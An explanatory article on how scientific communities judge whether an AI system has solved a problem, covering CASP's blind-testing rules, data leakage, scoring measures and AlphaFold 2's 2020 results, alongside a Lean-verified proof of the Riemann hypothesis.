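# How scientific communities decide whether an AI system has really solved a problem

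## What has to be settled before anyone can say a problem is solved

AI systems now answer scientific questions that had been open for decades, and each field has its own way of deciding whether an answer is right. Structural biology has the longest record of these decisions, and mathematics has the most recent.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the London company DeepMind, predicted the three-dimensional shapes of dozens of proteins at CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). CASP, which has run every two years since 1994, is a blind test, meaning that entrants cannot know the correct answers because these are not yet public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the predictions were about as accurate as experiments in most cases.

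On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

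People judge predictions and proofs on very different grounds when they call a problem solved. AlphaFold's predictions count as right because they agree with measurements, within a margin, for most of the proteins tried. A proof can't be judged by a margin or a success rate, because one invalid step that the argument depends on would leave the hypothesis unproved, however good the rest is.

Still, both verdicts needed a fixed statement of the problem, an answer or check that the claimant does not control, a standard of success, and a judge.

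Without a fixed statement of the problem, someone who claims to have solved it can narrow the question to fit their answer. Fixing the statement was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. A formal version was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, and the verifiers compared Alpöge's theorem with it. It was harder for proteins, because "the protein folding problem" had long referred to three questions.

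CASP checks entries against measured protein structures that the entrants have not seen. Mathematicians had no answer key for the Riemann hypothesis, so they rely instead on a procedure that anyone can rerun. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports rerunning it on servers at the University of Waterloo and finding no errors. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run it, so the check relied partly on a tool from the claimant's side, but the scripts are public and a sceptic can repeat the work without that tool.

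How accurate a solution must be depends on what people want to use it for. In *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, Dill and MacCallum (2012) wrote that a drug-discovery programme needs a structure with errors below 2 to 3 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). They estimated that the best predictions of the time were accurate enough for such uses on roughly a tenth of CASP's proteins.

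Two judges can also apply different standards to the same result. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, and the principles behind its rules cover both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The Lean community considers the matter closed, but the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated two weeks after the announcement, describes that understanding as still a long way off.

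### Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

Suppose a program only stores 1,000 multiple-choice questions and their answers. If an examiner tests it on 100 of those questions, it will score 100. On 100 new questions with four options each, it can only guess, so it will get about 25 right. The first score accurately measures what the program has stored, but it doesn't predict how the program will do on new questions.

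Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a machine-learning system during its training or tuning. This usually happens indirectly, as when the training data contain near-copies of the test items, or when developers try many versions of a system and keep whichever does best on the test. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 papers that documented errors in machine-learning work across 17 scientific fields. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat these figures as a lower bound because each field has its own words for the same mistake, so no search would find every case.

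Philosophers of science debated the general problem long before neural networks existed. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) gives the definitions that most of them now use. A hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published general relativity, but he seemingly did not use it to build the theory, so it counts as a prediction. Similarly, CASP can use proteins that a laboratory has already measured, provided that the measurements have not reached the predictors.

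The history of a hypothesis can affect how much people trust it, even when its fit to the data is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another writes down 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are all correct. Both people now assert the same sequence, supported by the same 99 results, but most people would trust only the second person about toss 100.

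Maher's explanation is that the 99 successes are evidence about the method. Let *R* mean that the second person has a reliable way of predicting tosses, and assume for simplicity that anyone without one is guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)<sup>99</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. After the tosses, the odds in favour of *R* are

$$\frac{P(R)}{(1/2)^{99}\,(1-P(R))}$$

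Someone who first gave *R* one chance in a billion should end with odds of about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> to one in its favour. The person who recited known results would have matched them with or without a method, so the chance that they have a method stays at one in a billion, and their prediction for toss 100 is still no better than chance. In biology, toss 100 corresponds to a protein that no laboratory has measured.

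There are good objections to requiring that a hypothesis be stated before the data are seen. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing added nothing, because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have independent grounds for it, and those grounds are what support it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo points to cases where fitting a claim to the data is harmless. If someone computes the mean of a class's test scores and asserts that the mean is that number, the claim comes straight from the data that support it, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false. Mayo's criterion is severity, meaning that passing a test supports a claim to the extent that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* suggests that accommodating known data is a defective method only where nothing guards against overfitting,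 which is when a theory follows the noise in its data along with the pattern.

Severity seems the most useful of these ideas for AI because it covers both of the opening cases. Alpöge and Claude built their proof to pass Lean's checker, but passing is still a severe test because a proof of a false statement would not pass unless the checker had a fault. A large neural network has enough adjustable numbers to fit a whole archive of protein structures and still fail on the next protein, so scoring it on hidden answers is a much more severe test than checking its fit to the archive.

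Dellsén adds that fitting a hypothesis to existing data has an advantage, because a researcher who states the hypothesis first has a motive to doctor the data that arrive later. Hiding the answers from the entrants does not remove this risk, so the people who hold the answers must also have no stake in who wins.

### Sequences, folds and known structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells use twenty standard kinds. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a compact three-dimensional shape, and a protein's function depends on that shape. Biologists call the shape's overall arrangement the fold.

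In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that the purified enzyme ribonuclease folds by itself in salty water. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) explains that, because nothing else from the cell was present, the information for folding had to lie in the protein's sequence. Later work found that some larger proteins get stuck without helper molecules, and that some proteins switch between folds. Still, the experiment gave people reason to think they could predict structure from sequence.

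Measuring a protein's structure can take months or years. Crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein and infer its structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Nuclear magnetic resonance indicates which atoms lie near each other from their behaviour in a magnetic field, and cryo-electron microscopy combines many images of frozen molecules. The results go into the public Protein Data Bank (PDB), which grew from about 1,600 structures in 1994 to almost 200,000 in 2022. Reading a protein's sequence is far quicker, and biologists have billions of sequences.

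Evolution provides clues to a protein's structure. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor tend to keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. Biologists write the related sequences in rows, with matching positions in the same column, and call the result a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes along with a compensating change in the other, so columns that vary together suggest which parts of the chain lie close in space. A relative whose structure is already in the PDB is even more useful, because it can serve as a template. Dill and MacCallum described prediction as usually easy with such a relative and much more difficult without one.

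AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, an alignment of evolutionarily related sequences and, where the PDB has them, a few template structures. It predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable the prediction is for each amino acid.

Similarity between related proteins can also leak test answers into training, since AlphaFold learned from structures in the PDB. Jumper and colleagues trained it on structures released up to 30 April 2018. They entered it in CASP and also tested it on 10,795 protein chains released after that date. A cut-off date alone doesn't prevent leakage, because a structure from 2019 may be nearly the same molecule as one from 2015. For their main accuracy figure, they therefore dropped every chain that shared more than 40% of its amino acids, over more than 1% of its length, with a structure from before the cut-off. That left 3,144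 chains, less than a third of the original test set.

### Three questions under one name

Dill and MacCallum split the protein folding problem into three questions: which structure a sequence adopts, which physical forces produce that structure, and what path the chain follows to reach it so fast.

Researchers know most of the forces that fold a protein chain. Hydrogen bonds and electric charges pull parts of the chain together, and oily amino acids end up in the core, away from water. Entropy works against folding, because a loose chain has many more possible arrangements than a compact one. Simulations can apply approximate versions of these forces to every atom and let the molecule move. A team led by David Shaw used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins, which folded and unfolded more than 400 times and reached shapes within 4.5 ångströms of the measured ones. As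 of 2012, the approach worked only for a limited set of small, simple folds.

The puzzle about the path goes back to Cyrus Levinthal in the late 1960s. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, repeat the arithmetic for a protein of 100 amino acids, which has at least 3<sup>200</sup> possible shapes. At 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds per shape, trying them all would take around 10<sup>80</sup> seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. Yet some proteins fold in microseconds. The accepted explanation, in outline, is that the chain's energy landscape resembles a funnel, so random jostling mostly carries the chain downhill towards the folded state without searching every shape. Dill and MacCallum accept the funnel but still conclude that the field lacks a folding mechanism.

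AlphaFold addresses only which structure a protein folds into. Chen and colleagues compare it to skipping to the last scene of a film, which shows how the story ends but not why. Balasco and colleagues tested how well it captures the forces behind folding, using a small protein called Gbeta1, for which earlier experiments had recorded the effect of mutations at every position. They gave AlphaFold versions of Gbeta1 with up to eight mutations, each of which can destroy the structure on its own in the laboratory, and AlphaFold still predicted the normal fold. The test covered only one protein, but Balasco and colleagues call the insensitivity to such mutations well known. It is what one would expect from a system that recognises which family a sequence belongs to without working out whether the molecule would hold together.

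Claims about AlphaFold often fail to separate the questions. A picture caption in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) says that artificial intelligence recently solved the question of how a string of molecules folds correctly into its shape. AlphaFold's developers, Jumper and colleagues, had made a narrower claim about "the structure prediction component" of the problem. Chen and colleagues would reserve the word "solving" for predictions that start from physics and chemistry. None of them disputes that AlphaFold's structures are accurate, so they disagree almost entirely about how to state the problem rather than about the evidence.

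In 2012, Dill and MacCallum proposed to stop asking whether protein folding is solved, because it had become a whole field of research rather than a single question. That is fair for the field, but the question is still worth asking about structure prediction, where a laboratory can measure the structure and an outsider can score the prediction against it. A similar test might one day be possible for the path a protein takes as it folds. A folding mechanism, as Dill and MacCallum define it, would have to explain in advance of the data why different proteins fold by different routes and at different speeds, and a list of final atomic positions doesn't include the routes or the speeds.

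## How CASP keeps the answers hidden from predictors

In the early 1990s several research groups reported rapid progress in working out protein structures from sequences. Some used simplified physics, and others used threading, in which a program scores how well a sequence fits each known fold. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that the methods did not live up to these reports in practice. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the structures. Postdiction need not be dishonest, since a researcher can fit a program to a known answer without meaning to. Biologists who wanted to use the programs had little way to tell such results from real predictions. Gu and Bourne, in *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*, say these users' worry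 about over-optimistic claims was one reason for independent testing.

John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, proposed testing prediction methods on structures that nobody had published yet. In *Blindfold predictions*, a notice written before the first CASP, he asked crystallographers for the sequences of proteins whose structures were nearly finished. A trial request to 12 laboratories had produced six candidates. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes the first round. The organisers found 33 proteins, but only 24 received any predictions, because some laboratories did not finish in time and others made their structures public too early. Thirty-five teams took part, but four people whom the organisers regarded as key in prediction without known structures did not. Two declined,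 and two agreed but never sent anything. A voluntary test reveals little about the methods of people who don't enter, and the same problem arose thirty years later with DeepMind.

"Plenty went wrong with these predictions", the organisers wrote, and they saw this as the main value of the exercise. They also argued that anyone who claimed to have a predictive method should from then on have to demonstrate it in a blind test.

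CASP has grown a great deal since. For CASP16, in 2024, 56 experimental groups from 15 countries supplied 101 targets, the molecules whose structures CASP asks participants to predict. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, count 110 research groups, 200 methods and more than 128,000 submissions. By the middle of the 2026 season 269 groups had registered for CASP17, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026). (One laboratory can register several groups.)

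### One target from start to finish

One of the CASP16 targets was T1206, a viral protein that occurs as a pair of identical chains. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Questions and Answers* explains that an experimental group can offer a protein like this through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the PDB. The main condition in CASP's 2024 call for targets was that the measurements stay out of public view until the predictions were in. The organisers needed the data by 15 August, but the laboratory could keep them confidential after that, so taking part did not force anyone to publish early.

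The organisers released each target of this kind three times over five weeks, with more information each time. Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, presented the schedule at the CASP16 conference. For T1206 it works out as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Organisers publish the sequence as T0206, without the number of chains |
| 3 | Deadline for servers |
| 14 | Deadline for human groups; organisers republish the target as T1206, with the number of chains |
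| 17 | Second deadline for servers; organisers release sequence alignments and predictions from ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2 |
| 28 | Second deadline for human groups; organisers release the target as T2206, with about 8,000 ready-made AlphaFold predictions |
| 35 | Final deadline |

A server is a program that receives the sequence and replies without human help. Human groups get more time to reply because they may combine several programs with their own judgement. Each group can usually send five predictions per target and must mark the one it believes is best. The assessors give that one the most weight, since a group with unlimited guesses would sometimes be right by luck. Every accepted submission gets a number as a record that the group predicted the target before the deadline.

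The measured structure often arrives later than the predictions. In most rounds the organisers already have 40 to 50% of the structures when laboratories propose the targets, but in CASP16 they had only about 20%, and the last one arrived on 15 September. Late arrival lowers the risk of a leak, but some structures never arrive, and the organisers had to cancel three targets in CASP16 and eleven in CASP12 for that reason.

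Once the organisers have a structure, they compute around twenty measures of how well each prediction agrees with it. They pass the results to assessors, independent experts who each judge one category and interpret its results. The assessors see each group's number but not its name. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) say in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)* that the CASP12 organisers revealed the groups' identities only after the assessors had reported their conclusions. Assessment in CASP16 was similarly blind until the assessors met in October. The groups then present their methods at a conference, usually in December, and the assessments appear in the journal *Proteins*.

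### Leaks, and a suspicion of cheating

Answers sometimes leak. In 2006 the PDB released the structure of target T0295 before predictions had closed. According to *Latest news from CASP7*, a notice to participants, the organisers closed the target a day early and cancelled all predictions received after 12 June. In CASP16 the organisers dropped two targets because preprints had appeared. They also dropped two first-stage targets because of a wrong sequence and an accidental disclosure of the number of chains.

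The organisers can act only on leaks they hear about. If a predictor learned a structure from a friend in the laboratory, the only sign might be a suspiciously accurate prediction.

In August 2020, the assessors had to consider whether a group had cheated. Group 427's predictions were so accurate that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group had either come close to solving the folding problem or "cheated somehow". Another assessor, Lupas, could test this with X-ray data on a membrane protein. His laboratory had held the data for almost a decade without managing to work out the protein's structure. An X-ray experiment records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays in each direction, but not the phases of the scattered waves (how they line up with one another), which are needed to compute the structure. A guess at the structure can supply the missing phases, but only if it is accurate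 enough.

The protein became target T1100. The laboratory readily solved the structure using predictions from group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind with AlphaFold 2. Other groups got the overall shape right but made too many local errors for their predictions to work.

This was a better test than an ordinary CASP target because nobody had the answer, so it couldn't have leaked. It was also a severe test in Mayo's sense, since a wrong prediction would very probably have failed. The result showed that the system could produce an accurate structure without copying one, so cheating was no longer a very plausible explanation for the system's other results. A single protein couldn't prove, however, that every other answer had stayed secret.

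### What the other rules prevent

CASP bars assessors from predicting in the categories they judge. Assessors who also competed could favour their own entries despite anonymity, because they would recognise them. CASP also lets assessors add their own measures, and a competing assessor might unintentionally choose one that suits a familiar method. Participants may not contact assessors directly, so they cannot point out which anonymous entry is theirs.

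Each group must describe its method in an abstract. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), a group that doesn't submit one gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. Without this rule, a company could take first place and advertise the result without telling the field how it was done. But the rule is fairly weak, because an abstract reveals much less than a working program would. When Lupas and colleagues described AlphaFold 2 in May 2021, months after the conference, they still had to rely on DeepMind's talk and other experts' interpretations of it.

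The organisers also have standard public methods run on the same targets as controls. Without them, a group could enter a public tool's output, do well, and present the result as its own advance. Something close to this happened with T1100, where 11 groups gave as their best answer the coordinates from tFold, a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent. A few of them made small changes first. In CASP16 the controls included ColabFold, an older program called AutoDock Vina for fitting small molecules into proteins, and AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. DeepMind did not enter that round, so the Swedish bioinformatician Arne Elofsson submitted predictions from the public AlphaFold 3 server. AlphaFold 3 was also a control on the drug companies' small-molecule targets, where it did clearly better than every entrant. A ranking of the entrants alone would have left out the best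 method available.

Prediction groups differ in how well they collect related sequences and in how they use them. The CASP16 organisers therefore asked for an extra prediction, built on ColabFold's alignment, so that the assessors could compare the rest of each method on equal inputs.

Finally, CASP publishes every prediction along with its scores, so a group can't report only its five best targets. Anyone who distrusts the assessors' choice of measure can rescore the predictions with a different one.

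### Holding back the number of chains

Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and biologists call the number of copies of each chain the complex's stoichiometry. Until 2024, CASP gave participants the stoichiometry along with the sequences. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that stoichiometry is hard to measure without solving the structure. CASP had in effect been giving away part of the answer, so its results for complexes measured performance on an easier task than most biologists face.

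CASP16 withheld the stoichiometry (how many copies of each chain a complex contains) for the first two weeks on 30 of its 40 protein complexes. Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues (2025), in *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, say they wanted to bring the test closer to real use, to find out which methods could predict stoichiometry at all, and to compare predictions made with and without it. For about 70% of targets, many groups found the right stoichiometry, usually by taking it from a related complex. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that the AlphaFold 3 server did worse, with the right stoichiometry in its first answer for 14 of 41 targets, a set that also included RNA. Zhang and colleagues, who assessed the complexes, found that groups' first-choice predictions improved notably once the organisers supplied the stoichiometry.

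The change opened a loophole in the scoring. The standard software matched each chain in the real structure to the best-fitting chain in the prediction and ignored any leftover predicted chains. A group could have packed several different guesses into one submission and received credit for whichever fitted. Zhang and colleagues wrote a replacement that also checks whether each predicted contact between chains appears in the real structure. It keeps the lower of the two scores, so a submission with many extra guesses scores poorly.

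CASP17 initially withheld the stoichiometry of all its protein targets. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first at predicting stoichiometry.

### Few targets, and no random sample

CASP16 received an enormous number of predictions for a small number of molecules. For instance, it had one target made only of DNA and eight complexes of a protein with an antibody or a nanobody (a small relative of an antibody). Antibody complexes matter for medicine and are hard for AlphaFold, because the two partners did not evolve together and their sequences hold few clues about where they touch. One group, kozakovvajda, got good results on five of the eight with a method built around older physics-based techniques. If the eight were a random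 sample of such complexes, the 95% confidence interval for the method's true success rate would run from about 24% to 91%, so Zhang and colleagues were right to say they could not firmly call this a breakthrough.

Larger target counts can mislead too. CASP16 had 233 targets in which a drug-like molecule binds a protein, but about 190 of them involved the same protein, autotaxin. These are in some ways variations on one problem, so a method that happens to suit autotaxin would look excellent.

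The targets in each CASP round are also limited to structures that laboratories happen to be finishing that summer. Experimenters pick proteins that interest them and that they think they can solve, so a success rate in CASP is not an estimate of the success rate across all proteins. The mix of targets changes between rounds too. Predictions of complexes seemed to improve from 2022 to 2024, but the assessors thought some of the gain might come from slightly easier targets. For CASP17, the organisers asked for kinds of molecules that current methods handle badly, including viral proteins and very large ones. This should make the round better at finding weaknesses but harder to compare with earlier ones.

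The choice of targets can now depend on AlphaFold. CAPRI, a related test that shares most of its protein complexes with CASP, screens candidates by running AlphaFold on them. When no measured structure is available yet, it uses AlphaFold's confidence scores to judge how hard a complex is to predict. The screening is meant to balance easy and difficult targets, which seems reasonable, but it also partly determines AlphaFold's success rate on them.

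### Who pays for the test

CASP depends on laboratories that donate the targets and on assessors who give up months they could spend on their own research. When illness forced a CASP12 assessor to stop, two members of his research group agreed to take over.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had long funded the data centre at the University of California, Davis, which needs money to pay its staff. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024), lists $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. In *CASP17?* (2025), a thread on the forum of the volunteer-computing project Rosetta@home, the user boboviz reposted press reports of what happened next. The organisers had applied for a renewal, but NIH gave them no reassurance. Emergency money from the university would last until 8 August, and the university told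 the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks. Before the end of July, Moult told the news outlet STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift. He did not disclose the amount but said it would support CASP for about twelve months.

DeepMind, whose system had won CASP's most famous round, was now paying for the next one. A donor would find it hard to corrupt the results directly, because dozens of unconnected laboratories hold the answers and the assessors know predictors only by group number. A more likely danger is that organisers who need the money avoid tests that would embarrass the donor. CASP17 shows no sign of this, since its organisers built it around problems that AlphaFold and related systems have failed to solve. John Jumper of DeepMind sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, but so do other leading predictors, including David Baker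 of the University of Washington.

The bigger problem is probably that the gift was a single payment. Scientific American reported in 2026 that Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, which gives the company less reason to pay again. CASP's 2026 web pages still credit an NIH institute as sponsor, though that line may predate the lapse.

### Related blind tests

CAPRI (Critical Assessment of PRedicted Interactions) tests how well methods predict the way proteins bind to each other. It used 31 of CASP16's 40 protein complexes and scored the predictions separately. CAPRI has kept the same criteria since it began, which makes its rounds easier to compare, whereas CASP's assessors can change theirs when a new problem arises. CAPRI also shuffles the predictions, removes the names and asks groups to pick the best ten. This tests whether anyone can recognise a good prediction without knowing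 the answer, as most biologists who use these tools have to.

RNA-Puzzles has run blind tests on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, since 2010 and has worked with CASP since 2022. In CASP16, two teams judged the RNA predictions independently, one of them with the RNA-Puzzles approach, so the result did not depend on one team's choice of measures. During the two years between CASP rounds, another project, CAMEO, automatically tests servers every week on structures that the PDB is about to release.

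In CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments), participants propose molecules that they think will bind to a given protein, and a laboratory then tests them. Nobody can leak a result in advance because the experiments take place only after the participants have submitted their proposals. CACHE therefore needs new laboratory work in every round, while CASP relies on measurements that someone was making anyway.

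The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R) ran blind tests for predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins before it closed. CASP began running such tests in 2022 but got its first data sets from drug companies only in 2024.

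## How closeness to experiment is measured, and what CASP declared solved

CASP's software scores a prediction by comparing the computed positions of atoms with the measured ones and reducing thousands of distances to a single number. The choice of score matters because the claim that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction rested mostly on one score, GDT_TS, passing 90 out of 100.

GDT_TS stands for global distance test, total score. It uses one backbone atom, the alpha carbon, from each residue (an amino acid in a chain). Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets*, describe how it works. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure as a rigid object and looks for the placement that brings the most alpha carbons within 1 ångström of their measured positions. It repeats the search for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If *P<sub>d</sub>*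 is the largest percentage of residues that fit within *d* ångströms, then

$$\text{GDT\_TS}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Suppose 70% of the residues fit within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5.

Very different errors can produce the same GDT_TS score. A prediction gets 90 if 60% of its residues are within 1 ångström and the other 40% are between 1 and 2 ångströms off, or if nine-tenths of the chain is nearly perfect and the last tenth points in the wrong direction. GDT_TS ignores side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and do much of a protein's chemistry. It also doesn't rise when errors already below 1 ångström get smaller. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter variant, GDT_HA, which uses cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and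 4 ångströms.

Most biologists know an older measure better, the root mean square deviation or RMSD. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom *i*, and there are *N* atoms, then

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^{\,2}}$$

Squaring the distances gives large errors a lot of weight. If a prediction of a 100-residue protein has 95 residues 0.5 ångströms off and a loose tail of five residues 20 ångströms off, its RMSD is √((95 × 0.25 + 5 × 400) / 100), or about 4.5 ångströms. (Shifting the whole prediction towards the tail would lower this a little.) A prediction with every residue 4.5 ångströms off has the same RMSD but is a much worse guide to the protein. The GDT_TS score is 95 for the prediction with the bad tail and 25 for the other. A few bad residues also raise the RMSD for real proteins. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues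 (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, cite a large test by DeepMind in which AlphaFold's RMSD was 2.3 ångströms over all residues but 1.5 without the worst 5%.

RMSD and GDT_TS both require laying one structure over the other, which is a problem when a protein has two compact parts, or domains, joined by a hinge. If a program predicts both domains perfectly but gets the hinge angle wrong, no single placement fits both, so both scores get much worse. The local distance difference test, or lDDT, avoids this by comparing distances within each structure. For every atom, it takes the distances to neighbours within 15 ångströms in the measured structure, finds the fraction that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four fractions. Most of an atom's neighbours are in its own domain, so a wrong hinge angle lowers the score only slightly.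 AlphaFold's confidence score for each residue, pLDDT, is its estimate of that residue's lDDT.

CASP also handles hinges by cutting some targets into domains and scoring each one separately. In 2020 the organisers and assessors divided 68 single-chain targets into 96 evaluation units. The main score therefore barely measures whether a method places the domains correctly relative to each other, and CASP assessed that separately on ten targets.

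### Ranking the groups

A score of 70 may be excellent on one target and poor on another, so assessors don't simply average the scores when they rank groups. They convert each one into a z-score,

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the group's score on a target, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of all groups' scores on that target. If the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, a group that scores 80 has a z-score of 2. The assessors then add up each group's z-scores over the targets.

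For the difficult targets of 2020, Kinch and colleagues combined z-scores for GDT_TS and for another measure of overall shape. They also included z-scores for physical plausibility (for instance, whether atoms collide), with a tenth of the weight. Other combinations would have been defensible, so they tried 25 scoring schemes. The same seven groups ranked highest in 20 of them, and none of the changes they describe affected first place.

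Z-scores measure a group's lead over its rivals, not how good its predictions are. If every group had scored 20 points higher on every target, all the z-scores would have stayed the same. A group could win by a large margin in a round where every prediction was useless, so CASP needed an absolute standard before it could call the problem solved.

### Where the threshold of 90 came from

Measured structures contain errors, so even a perfect prediction of the real molecule would probably have a GDT_TS below 100. In their overview of the 2020 round, CASP14, the organisers Moult and colleagues estimated the limit from plots of the best scores against target difficulty in each earlier round. The trend lines reached about 90 for the easiest targets, where predictors could copy most of the structure from a closely related protein, and the organisers took this as roughly the best agreement anyone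 could expect. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms, and 80 to about 2.5.

This is a fairly weak argument for putting the limit at 90. Earlier predictions might have stopped there because of measurement errors, or because even a close relative's structure is slightly different, and the plot doesn't show which. In CASP14 the line started at about 95, which suggests that 90 had not been the limit for easy targets. A more direct way to find the limit is to compare two independent measurements of the same protein, as Terwilliger and colleagues later did.

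The organisers could also have chosen a much lower threshold. A prediction with a GDT_TS above about 50 usually has the right fold. The best predictions in 2018 scored over 60 even on the hardest targets, and Moult and colleagues write that this already amounted to a solution of the problem "as classically defined" for most targets. But CASP didn't announce a solution until the 2020 results. By then the standard had risen from getting the fold right to matching the accuracy of experiments.

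### AlphaFold 2's results in 2020

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), reports that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets. The median was 87.0 on free-modelling targets, which have no detectable relative of known structure to use as a template. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the 96 evaluation units.

On the 38 units that were free-modelling targets or close to it, AlphaFold 2's first-choice predictions averaged 84.6. Kinch and colleagues also averaged the best first-choice prediction from any other group for each target, which gave 66.5, about 18 points lower. AlphaFold 2's average z-score on these targets was 2.51, against 1.02 for the next group, David Baker's. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives the two groups' summed z-scores for the round as 244.0 and 92.1.

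AlphaFold 2 also leads on a measure other than GDT_TS. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares several methods by TM-score, which measures overall shape on a scale from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 and Baker's group 0.74. The gap was wider on targets without templates, where AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 and Baker's group 0.61.

AlphaFold 2's lead varied a lot from target to target. For a coronavirus protein called ORF8, it scored 87.0 and the next best group scored 42.9. But on about 40% of the difficult targets, another group came within 15% of AlphaFold 2's score, and another group beat it on four targets in the whole round. The groups as a whole had improved since 2018.

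The targets were probably harder to predict than the average new structure. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes that a recently measured structure picked at random from the Protein Data Bank would usually be easier than a CASP target.

Some of AlphaFold 2's lower scores may reflect errors in the measurements. Moult and colleagues found that predictions matched experiment less closely where the experimental data were poorer, and the hardest targets had the poorest data. Most of those targets came from low-resolution X-ray work, cryo-electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), while 90% of the easiest ones came from better X-ray data. The organisers therefore could not tell whether AlphaFold 2 did slightly worse on proteins without known relatives or whether the laboratories had measured those proteins less accurately.

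Two of the three lowest scores were for proteins measured by NMR. One moves a great deal, so the prediction may match one of the shapes it takes. For the other, the best predictions fitted the raw NMR data better than the laboratory's structure did. The third low score was for a component of a bacterial flagellum, a structure of 52 chains that bend one another, and the predictors had not been told how it was assembled. The assessor Daniel Rigden also examined seven targets where the best predictions were wrong only in small regions. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural position.

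As these cases show, CASP's blind assessment can rank methods reliably only while the measured structures are much more accurate than the predictions. Once a prediction is about as accurate as the measurement, a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

### What the organisers claimed and what the press reported

CASP's press release *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* announced the result on 30 November 2020. In it, Kryshtafovych described the problem as "largely solved for single proteins", and a footnote specified that the targets were single proteins or domains, not complexes. John Moult was vaguer in a Nature report, which Scientific American republished as *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*: "In some sense the problem is solved." The organisers' overview, published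 a year later, limits the claim to "single, ordered, proteins". "Ordered" excludes proteins, or parts of them, that have no fixed shape.

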